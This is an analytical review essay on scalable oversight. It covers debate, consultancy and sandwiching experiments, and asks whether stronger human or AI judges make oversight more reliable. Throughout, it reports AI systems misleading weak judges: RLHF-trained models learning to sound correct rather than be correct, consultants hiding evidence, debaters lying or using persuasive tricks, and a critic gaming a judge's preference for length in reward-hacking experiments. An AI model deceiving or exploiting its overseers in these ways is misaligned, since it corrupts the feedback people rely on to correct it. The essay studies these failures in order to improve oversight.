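# Do stronger human judges make AI oversight work better? Judge ability in debate, amplification and related schemes

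## Scalable oversight and the job of the human judge

Scalable oversight is a set of methods meant to let a weaker supervisor accurately judge the work of a stronger AI system. The supervisor, or judge, is sometimes a person, but in many experiments a smaller AI model stands in for one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the difficulty of aligning AI systems in training with limited human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in terms of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A developer can pay for more hours of human attention, but extra hours do little for a judge who can't follow the work, so the 2022 definition makes the judge's own ability part of the problem.

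### Where human feedback stops working

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings. Developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well. RLHF relies on people being able to check an answer faster and more easily than they could write a good one.

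*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes only the score, which imitates human approval. Approval tracks correctness only as far as raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they can't, an answer that looks right scores as high as one that is right, so the model learns to sound truthful.

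Better raters can fix some errors in human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable problems and the limits of human intelligence as fundamental ones, meaning that a developer would have to stop relying on plain human feedback to overcome them.

In practice the two kinds of failure often occur together. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise answers and ran it over ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". It found hundreds of errors. They also planted bugs in code and compared the critic with paid contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each example. The contractors caught far fewer bugs. The researchers found that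 the main reason was that contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by their lack of knowledge of particular libraries, and then by some bugs being very hard to spot. A good part of the shortfall therefore came from effort and knowledge, so more intelligence alone may not fix it.

The evidence that weak raters *cause* misleading models is weaker than its reputation suggests. Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on questions about long stories and gave human evaluators three minutes per answer. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. In one version, the evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the experiments' code cut the stories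 so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained the answer, and that the reward model was never given the story at all. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they reran. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the original experiments are a poor guide to the size of that incentive.

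### One question under three protocols

A protocol is the set of rules for who argues, what the judge sees, and how the judge reaches a verdict. The main protocols are easiest to compare on a single question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the question of where to go on holiday, with Alaska and Bali as the candidates. The example needs a few extra details to have a right answer, so suppose the traveller, who is the judge, wants warm weather, leaves in a month, has no valid passport, and has never heard of the expedited passport service, which takes two weeks. Bali is then the correct answer.

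In direct answering, the judge decides alone. She would like to go to Bali but picks Alaska because she remembers the passport problem. Her reasoning is sound, but she lacks one fact. Direct answering is the baseline for the other protocols, since a protocol that cannot beat it has not helped the judge.

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the assigned version, a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends. If the consultant draws Bali, it tells her about the expedited service and she gets the question right. If it draws Alaska, it agrees that the passport is a problem, truthfully quotes the ordinary waiting time, and steers her away when she asks whether there is any way round it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up as a deliberate worst case of RLHF, in which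 the judge cannot trust the expert and nobody else is there to object. In the paper's sessions, where people played the consultant, 52% of judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

Open consultancy lets the consultant choose its answer. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's reply. If the model knows about expedited passports, the traveller goes to Bali, but if it also overlooks them, she goes to Alaska with the model's endorsement. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested open consultancy with AI judges and found them about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer.

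Debate puts two AI systems on opposite sides of a question, such as where to go on vacation. One proposes Bali. The other replies that the passport will not arrive in time. The first answers that the expedited service takes two weeks, and the second has no reply. The judge only has to check that one claim, without having known about the service or thought to ask. In open debate, one debater chooses its side and the opponent must take the other. Kenton and colleagues' judges did a bit worse in open debate than in open consultancy when that debater had chosen correctly, and a lot better when it had chosen wrongly.

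Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measure it for debate by having two copies of the same model argue, so that neither answer gets the better advocate. For assigned consultancy they run each question twice and take the mean:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when it defends the wrong one)

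In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the correct answer on half the questions and the wrong answer on the other half. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. This makes assigned consultancy a weak baseline for debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

Judges' accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing the experiment's set-up. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Much of that gain presumably came from information asymmetry, since the debaters had read the stories and could quote them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave debaters no hidden text. They chose obscure scientific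 and technical topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy did not raise it.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues begin by ranking tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot do others but can judge the result, such as whether a simulated robot has done a backflip. On harder tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so someone has to point it out. The alleged flaw may itself be wrong, which someone else then has to point out, and so on. They propose debate, a zero-sum game between two agents, to handle all these levels at once. Both agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

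"AI safety via debate" compares debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch a second copy of the program answer it, watch the game play out, and count the score. Fully explaining why the move was good would take an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a single game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, in a debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, the debaters go straight to the point that decides the answer instead of listing every consideration, because a debater who strays from that point loses.

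This also affects the opening answer, because an agent that opens with a poor destination should expect to lose to an opponent that names a better one. Its best policy is therefore to open with the best destination. The hope is that training on many such games produces agents that are honest from the start.

All of this depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues present as their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by abandoning it while the other remains honest. They say that the claim has to be tested empirically and may hold in some settings and fail in others.

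The assumption depends as much on the judge as on the debaters. Suppose the Alaska debater lies and says that the government has suspended expedited passports. The other debater can refute this by pointing to the passport office's website, but only if the judge can find the page, read it and give it more weight than a confident assertion. To a judge who can't, the lie and the refutation look equally credible. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's debate research, wants debaters to back factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or a piece of code to run. He also wants judges to stay at 50–50 when neither side has made a complete case, which would make holding off judgment a large part of their job.

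Irving and colleagues also worried about this. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debater could open with a falsehood the judge is inclined to believe. They infer from a theorem in complexity theory that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the ability of the AI systems limits what debate can do. They did not know whether people are above that threshold. In case people are not, they suggest taking majority votes among judges, giving better judges more weight, improving instructions, training judges, and working out which questions to keep away from human judges.

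The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a small image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and a version that saw four was right 48.2% of the time. When two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9% and 85.2% respectively. The gap between the two judges shrank from 11.2 points to 3.7, as one would expect if a good protocol makes up for a weak judge. I wouldn't rely on this result, since the judges differed in how much they saw and hardly at all in skill, and reading pixels is very different from weighing arguments.

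In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a related scheme called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, giving those to copies of the current AI system, and combining the answers. Developers train the system to imitate the person working with that help, then repeat the process with the improved system.

### Answering one question or training a model

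A judge's verdict has two uses. One is to act on it, as when the traveller reads the debate and books a flight. A wrong verdict then spoils one holiday.

The other is to use it as a training signal, which is feedback that developers use to adjust a model. In Bowman's scheme, a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Over many debates, these rewards shape how both debaters behave. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

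When a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, her random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but if she always falls for the same trick, the model learns to use it. The direction of the error matters too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Debate helped in three of their five model pairings, and in those three it cut wrongful approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with open consultancy.

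Most debate experiments, including nearly all of those with human judges, test only the first use. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this was true of their 2024 work, and noted that the theory promises accurate supervision only once training has converged. Direct evidence on the second use is recent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's solution, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. When a second player also criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The benefit depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic learned to write at length and won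 almost every game, because the judge favoured long answers.

These results come from research settings. *Comprehension Audits* reports that, as of October 2026, no frontier AI company had been documented using such a protocol in production.

### What a stronger judge might change

Judge strength means how accurately a judge decides under a given protocol. If developers increase it by recruiting better judges, training them, or (as some people propose) raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means, what improves, by how much, and up to what limit?

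A stronger judge could improve accuracy on a single question, resistance to exploitation in training, or the range of questions that anyone can settle at all. These won't necessarily improve together. For example, a judge could become much more accurate on average and still have a weakness that a model would learn to exploit in training.

Any gain from a stronger judge should be compared with the effect of changing the protocol for the same judge. In the 2026 training experiments, weakening the judge further led the model to exploit it sooner, and one more round of debate offset this effect. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a case where the better protocol depended on the judge. Having two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step, instead of debating, raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and lowered those of two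 stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

Bowman named two cases in which his scheme would break down. On some questions, the simplest argument for the correct answer may be too complex for any human judge. Judges may also have blind spots that no amount of practice removes; after months of training, his group's judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. A more intelligent judge could presumably follow longer arguments, but it is much less clear that she would have fewer blind spots. If Irving and colleagues are right about a threshold, and ordinary people with good instructions are already past it, a more intelligent judge would add little, because the AI systems would be what limits debate.

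## What makes one judge stronger than another

Two judges can be equally accurate for very different reasons, and a developer who wants better judges has to know which ingredient is missing.

Reasoning ability lets a judge follow a long argument and notice where it fails. Subject knowledge lets her spot a false claim without needing an argument. Access to evidence determines which claims she can check. Judging skill includes habits, such as asking for a quotation before believing a summary, and calibration, which means being right about 80% of the time when she feels 80% sure. She also needs to be careful and have enough time. Resistance to bias is a separate ability. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, using devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies.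 The 369 human judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

Cognitive enhancement would most directly improve a judge's reasoning. It would not give her access to documents that the protocol hides from her or knowledge of a field such as surgery, though it might help her learn the field faster.

### Hard cases

Suppose the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali once worked in a passport office. She knows about expedited passport service, so she picks Bali whether or not two AI systems argue in front of her. She is a very strong judge on this question, but the debate didn't help her. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, therefore want experimenters to choose questions that the judge can't already answer. Otherwise honest debaters win however good or bad the judge is at judging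 debates.

This problem appeared in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired five people to answer exam questions and five to answer questions about short stories, with and without an AI assistant. Without help, one person in each group did far better than the others, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. The researchers dropped both people from the results. They couldn't rule out cheating, but they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, so memory and reading speed probably explain the two strongest judges' scores.

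Even a brilliant judge may be unable to settle a debate if she can't see the evidence. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that both debaters see and the judge doesn't. If one debater says heads and the other says tails, her intelligence doesn't help. But a tiny amount of evidence can be enough if the protocol uses it well. In a game Irving and Askell built, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. The honest player can press the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller patches until one pixel exposes the lie. The honest player won most informal games, but Irving and Askell distrusted this result, partly because human liars give themselves away in ways that an AI system might not.

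A slow, careful judge can look weak under a short time limit and strong under a longer one. The stories in Bowman and colleagues' reading test run to about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. Working alone, they got 48.6% of the four-option questions right, while the best published score for people without a time limit is 93.5%. The two figures come from different people, but the questions are meant to suit any college-educated reader, so most of the gap presumably comes from the time limit. Another 25 minutes would probably help these judges more than any plausible increase in intelligence.

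### Starting level, gain and limit

A stronger judge can change accuracy through her starting level, her gain and her limit. The starting level is her accuracy when she answers alone. The gain is how steeply her accuracy rises as the AI help improves, for instance when strong debaters replace weak ones. The limit is the accuracy beyond which better help adds nothing.

Suppose Ann scores 60% alone and Beth scores 75%, but neither gets past 80%, however good the debaters. Carla scores 60% alone but reaches 95% with the best debaters. Beth does best in a test without AI help, but she does no better than Ann when both have the best debaters. For supervising systems far more capable than people, only judges like Carla are worth looking for, but a test of unaided ability would score her the same as Ann and below Beth.

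When researchers swap in a more capable judge and accuracy rises, the new judge may have weighed the debate better or simply known more of the answers. Carro and colleagues separate the two by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. They found that judges who started out less confident gained more from debate.

### The threshold idea

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It takes a strong judge beyond her own ability, because she can follow arguments she could not have constructed, check them against facts, and drop a bias once someone points it out. If a judge instead rewards arguments that confirm her prejudices, debaters will make more of them. Irving and Askell therefore expect, as the 2018 proposal did, that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. Below the threshold, the best strategy is to exploit the judge, so more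 skilled debaters make the outcome worse.

They call this model an intuition. The region between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them.

A version of this threshold does hold for voting. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote of independent judges is more accurate than a single judge if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 68% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

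Two months later, in the talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) added that humans seem close to the threshold, which he defined in terms of "reasoning ability and morality". That would be a strange coincidence, so he suggested a historical explanation. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world from around 70,000 BC. Perhaps they did so by crossing a similar reasoning threshold, and are still near it because they crossed it recently.

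This argument is weak. The ability to build a technological civilisation and the ability to tell honest superhuman debaters from dishonest ones need not appear at the same point, and the history has no obvious bearing on morality. Irving called the threshold mostly an educated guess, and had tried and failed to build a satisfactory mathematical model of it. But whether he was right matters a lot, because a small increase in ability would make a large difference to judges just below the threshold. His suggestions for widening the safety margin included studying how people judge and imposing structure and politeness on debates, but not raising human intelligence.

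Irving and Askell thought that people could find or train good judges. Their model was the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's study of forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept their lead for years. These amateurs succeeded through particular methods and habits of thought, which improved with practice. Irving and Askell hoped for similar "superjudges", but warned that subject expertise may be a poor way to identify them. They left open whether skill at weighing arguments carries over from one subject to another.

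One of their informal trials shows that a judge can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In the next trial, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge picked the honest debater, as did everyone who later read the transcript.

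### Sandwiching

To test a judge, researchers need to know the right answer, but scalable oversight is meant for questions where nobody does. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the results only at the end. For example, people who can't code might supervise a coding model, or people who barely know French might supervise a translation model. If non-experts can learn to get this right the first time, their method might still work when no experts can check it.

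The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a stronger model on software work that they can't fully specify or check, and an expert only evaluates the outcome.

Sandwiching mostly tests judges who lack knowledge. Cotra's non-programmers may be as intelligent as the programmers, and a reader commenting on her post suggested making weak judges by giving capable people too little time or withholding facts from them. A method that helps these judges may not help someone who cannot follow the argument however long she studies it, and people may be in that position with a much more capable AI system. Cotra guessed that if the same techniques had worked for people at several levels of ability, they would probably keep working once a model slightly surpassed the best humans at a task. That guess is reasonable, but it gives little reassurance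 about models far more capable than any human.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The exam questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional tests, and the stories from QuALITY, a reading benchmark.

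| Who answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant closed a little over half of the gap between an unaided person and the experts on the exam questions, and a little under two-thirds on the reading. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning, to ask about each option separately after clearing the conversation, and to request quotations they could look up. They were still overconfident. On the exam questions where the weighted vote had 99% confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

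### How much of the gain was knowledge

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. The gap was wider in a second dataset from the same researchers, at 3.6 against 5.8. One might expect the reverse if cross-examining the model was what helped, but harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so these figures don't prove that questioning the model was useless. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

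Some arithmetic shows how far this strategy could go. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers, and the model is right on a share *m* of the rest, then

accuracy of the pair = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

A person who scores 57.2% on four-option questions could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. The model alone also scored 57.2%. If that person took the model's answer instead of guessing, they would score 75.6%, and people working with the model actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model presumably does worse on questions that people find hard, but this strategy involves no evaluation of the model's arguments. The same calculation gives 72% for the reading questions, well below the actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions, and participants could check the model's claims against the story.

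If the model is as accurate on the questions the person knows as on the others, the pair beats it by *k* × (1 − *m*), which is 18 points in this example. With the same person and a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain is 2 points. It falls to zero once the model has learned everything the person knows, so a more knowledgeable judge looks like a better overseer only until the model catches up. People contribute most where the model is unsure. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the model was more accurate than human raters on claims where its confidence was high and less accurate where its confidence was low.

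Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model, which got 75% right when asked directly. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, although an exploratory analysis found that it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

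The participants also took four reasoning tests, which makes this one of the few direct checks on whether better reasoners are better judges. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with skill at syllogisms (0.15), and not detectably with the other two tests. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. But each person answered only four questions, and the resulting noise in the accuracy scores weakens any correlation, so the real link could be a good deal stronger.

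The second experiment gave judges more time and access to evidence. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Professional experience in medicine or law made no significant difference. In both groups, research left people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply to simple protocols and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

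Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored lower than 98% of those 106. The group without AI answers was tiny, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. If the pattern holds up, though, showing judges the model's answer first lowers the best judges' accuracy towards the model's and raises the worst judges', so a developer would gain little from finding stronger judges.

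## Experiments that vary the strength of AI judges

Human judges who differ only in ability are hard to find. AI models make the comparison easier, because a researcher can give a weak model and a strong one the same questions and debaters and see which judges better. Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind in 2024.

The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine sets, with every question cut down to two options, one of them right. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, who argued for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model and the weakest of the four), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each judge also answered the questions alone, which gives the direct-answering baseline.

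In three of the nine sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In another five, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any advantage the debaters had came from ability. The ninth set used images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it. This is how debate compared with the same judge answering alone:

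| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if debate really made none.

On the reading questions, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped all four more. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a debate between two stronger models quoting from it. When a judge lacks evidence and can be given it, that is the best remedy. The last column matters more for overseeing systems more able than their judges, and its results look much less encouraging.

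### The middle band

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to gain much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to gain from debaters with exactly the same knowledge. On this reading, debate helps most when the judge is strong enough to follow the argument but weaker than the debaters.

A toy model shows why such a band could exist. Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share *k* of two-option questions and guesses the rest. In a debate, the dishonest side talks the judge out of a known answer with probability *e*. On the questions the judge doesn't know, it picks the honest side with probability *d*. Then

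gain from debate = (1 − *k*) × (*d* − ½) − *k* × *e*

The first term is what the judge learns, and the second is what it loses by listening to a clever case for the wrong answer. Here are three invented judges:

| Judge | *k* | *d* | *e* | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| Middling | 50% | 65% | 5% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong | 90% | 70% | 5% | 95% | 92.5% |

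The weak judge can't tell the honest debater from the dishonest one, so debate doesn't help it and slightly lowers its accuracy. The strong judge can tell them apart fairly often, but it has few questions left on which this could help.

Listening to the debate makes the strong judge less accurate, but it is still the most accurate of the three. The band describes how much debate adds to a judge's accuracy, and a developer who wants correct verdicts should care more about the judge's final accuracy. In the real experiment too, judging ability roughly followed general capability. Gemma 7B was the worst judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about level, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best.

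The evidence for the band is weak. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good judges, but the gain was significant at the 5% level for only one of them. That looks like the same small effect measured twice. The p-value of 0.037 is also weak evidence because it was the only significant gain among four judges. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate had a small benefit or none when nothing was hidden from the judge.

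Gemini Pro 1.5 was above the band only because the debaters were no better than it was, and it might well gain from stronger debaters. For human judges, the lower edge of the band matters more. That edge could be a fixed level of competence, as in Irving's threshold idea, so that a judge who has passed it stays past it however capable the debaters become. Or it could be a maximum gap in ability between judge and debaters, in which case every improvement in AI pushes some judges below the edge. An experiment with four judges and one debater can't show which is right.

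In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge and varied the debaters from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5, with each giving one opening argument. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate on the reading questions. On tasks where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, they differed less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Khan and colleagues had found a larger effect on a reading task.

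### Trying to improve the judge by prompting

Kenton and colleagues also tried simple ways to improve the same judge. Showing it up to six worked examples made no significant difference. Asking it to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They guess that when a weak judge works through the question itself, it disregards the better reasoning it was given.

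They also guess that a model may be much better at answering questions than at judging debates, because developers train models largely on direct questions and seldom on weighing two opposed speeches. If so, fine-tuning a judge on debates might help more than using a more capable model. Fine-tuning would improve the model's judging skill without changing its reasoning ability.

Newer models have long since replaced all four judges, and findings about language models often weaken or fail to hold on later ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the claims as expired and another 34% as weakened. Claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters did slightly better than average, but only three of those ten persisted or grew stronger.

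It is also unclear how well a weak model stands in for a person. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's mistakes but not those of weaker AI judges. The band might therefore be in a different place or have a different width for human judges.

### The critic's usable advantage

Elasky and colleagues returned to the question in May 2026 with newer models and a different protocol. One copy of a strong model writes a solution to a problem and defends it. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. Neither copy has to argue for a position it would not choose. A weaker model, the judge, which sees the whole problem and solution, then labels the solution right or wrong. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic.

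The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out an abstract rule from examples of coloured grids. A program can check the answers to both kinds.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for rejections and one for approvals. The F1 score for rejections combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct, and the score for approvals does the same for right solutions. If 70% of solutions are right and a judge approves everything, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is only 41%, because it never rejects a wrong solution.

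| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from adding the critic, in points | Verdicts with independent checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
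| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The last column covers only verdicts that turned out to be correct, and for the code tasks it rests on samples of transcripts.

Three critic-judge pairings gained about 14 to 16 points and two gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the critic offered a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

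Every critic was better than its judge at solving problems, and every strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. But in the two failed pairings, the critic had little or no advantage over its judge at checking. The gpt-oss critic was very slightly worse than its judge, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 0.7 points better than the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where the second part held. The task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The strong model's program ruled out a total as too small only if *s* was less than *n*. But the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has *n* nodes and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have one each. Without a critic, the judge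 retraced the sample inputs, found that they worked, and approved the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a failing input. Without needing to be an expert programmer, the judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that no tree could total less than 5, and rejected the program.

In a gpt-oss case, the program was right for every input from 1 upwards but wrong for 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks, and in the row for 0 it cited a special case that did not exist in the code. It then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence. A more capable critic would not have helped this judge, because the critic had already raised the decisive objection.

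### Whether raw ability predicted the split

According to Elasky and colleagues' paper, neither the judge's raw ability nor the gap in solo performance between the two models predicted which pairings would gain. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles alone and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming tasks alone and gained almost nothing. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had nearly identical gaps, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but opposite results.

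After readers told them that the first summary in their post undersold the results, Elasky and colleagues added that debate helped when the judge was "above a capabilities threshold". The programming results in the table give this some support, since the judge that solved 65% of the tasks gained from debate and the judges that solved 59% and 52% did not. Comparing judges across the two kinds of task is unreliable, because the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems and a low puzzle score is little evidence of how weak a model is. In the paper, Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their pairings cannot cleanly separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in capability. General ability may therefore still matter, perhaps by making judges more likely to check things. They report in the post that the least capable judges checked less often and made more reasoning errors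 when they did.

The two conditions also failed together, since no pairing had a critic with a real edge and a judge that would not check, or a critic with no edge and a judge that checked everything. The gpt-oss judge did far less of its own checking once a critic was present, yet its labels got no worse. We would expect this if the judge replaced its own opinion with an equally good one, and then the critic's lack of an edge might be enough to explain the null result. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings and call their condition a hypothesis that fits their experiments, and it deserves no more weight than that.

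The size of the gains is also uncertain. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. The original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, which mostly made it reject correct solutions when it heard only the consultant. This lowered the baseline that debate was compared with. The gpt-oss pair gained nothing under either prompt.

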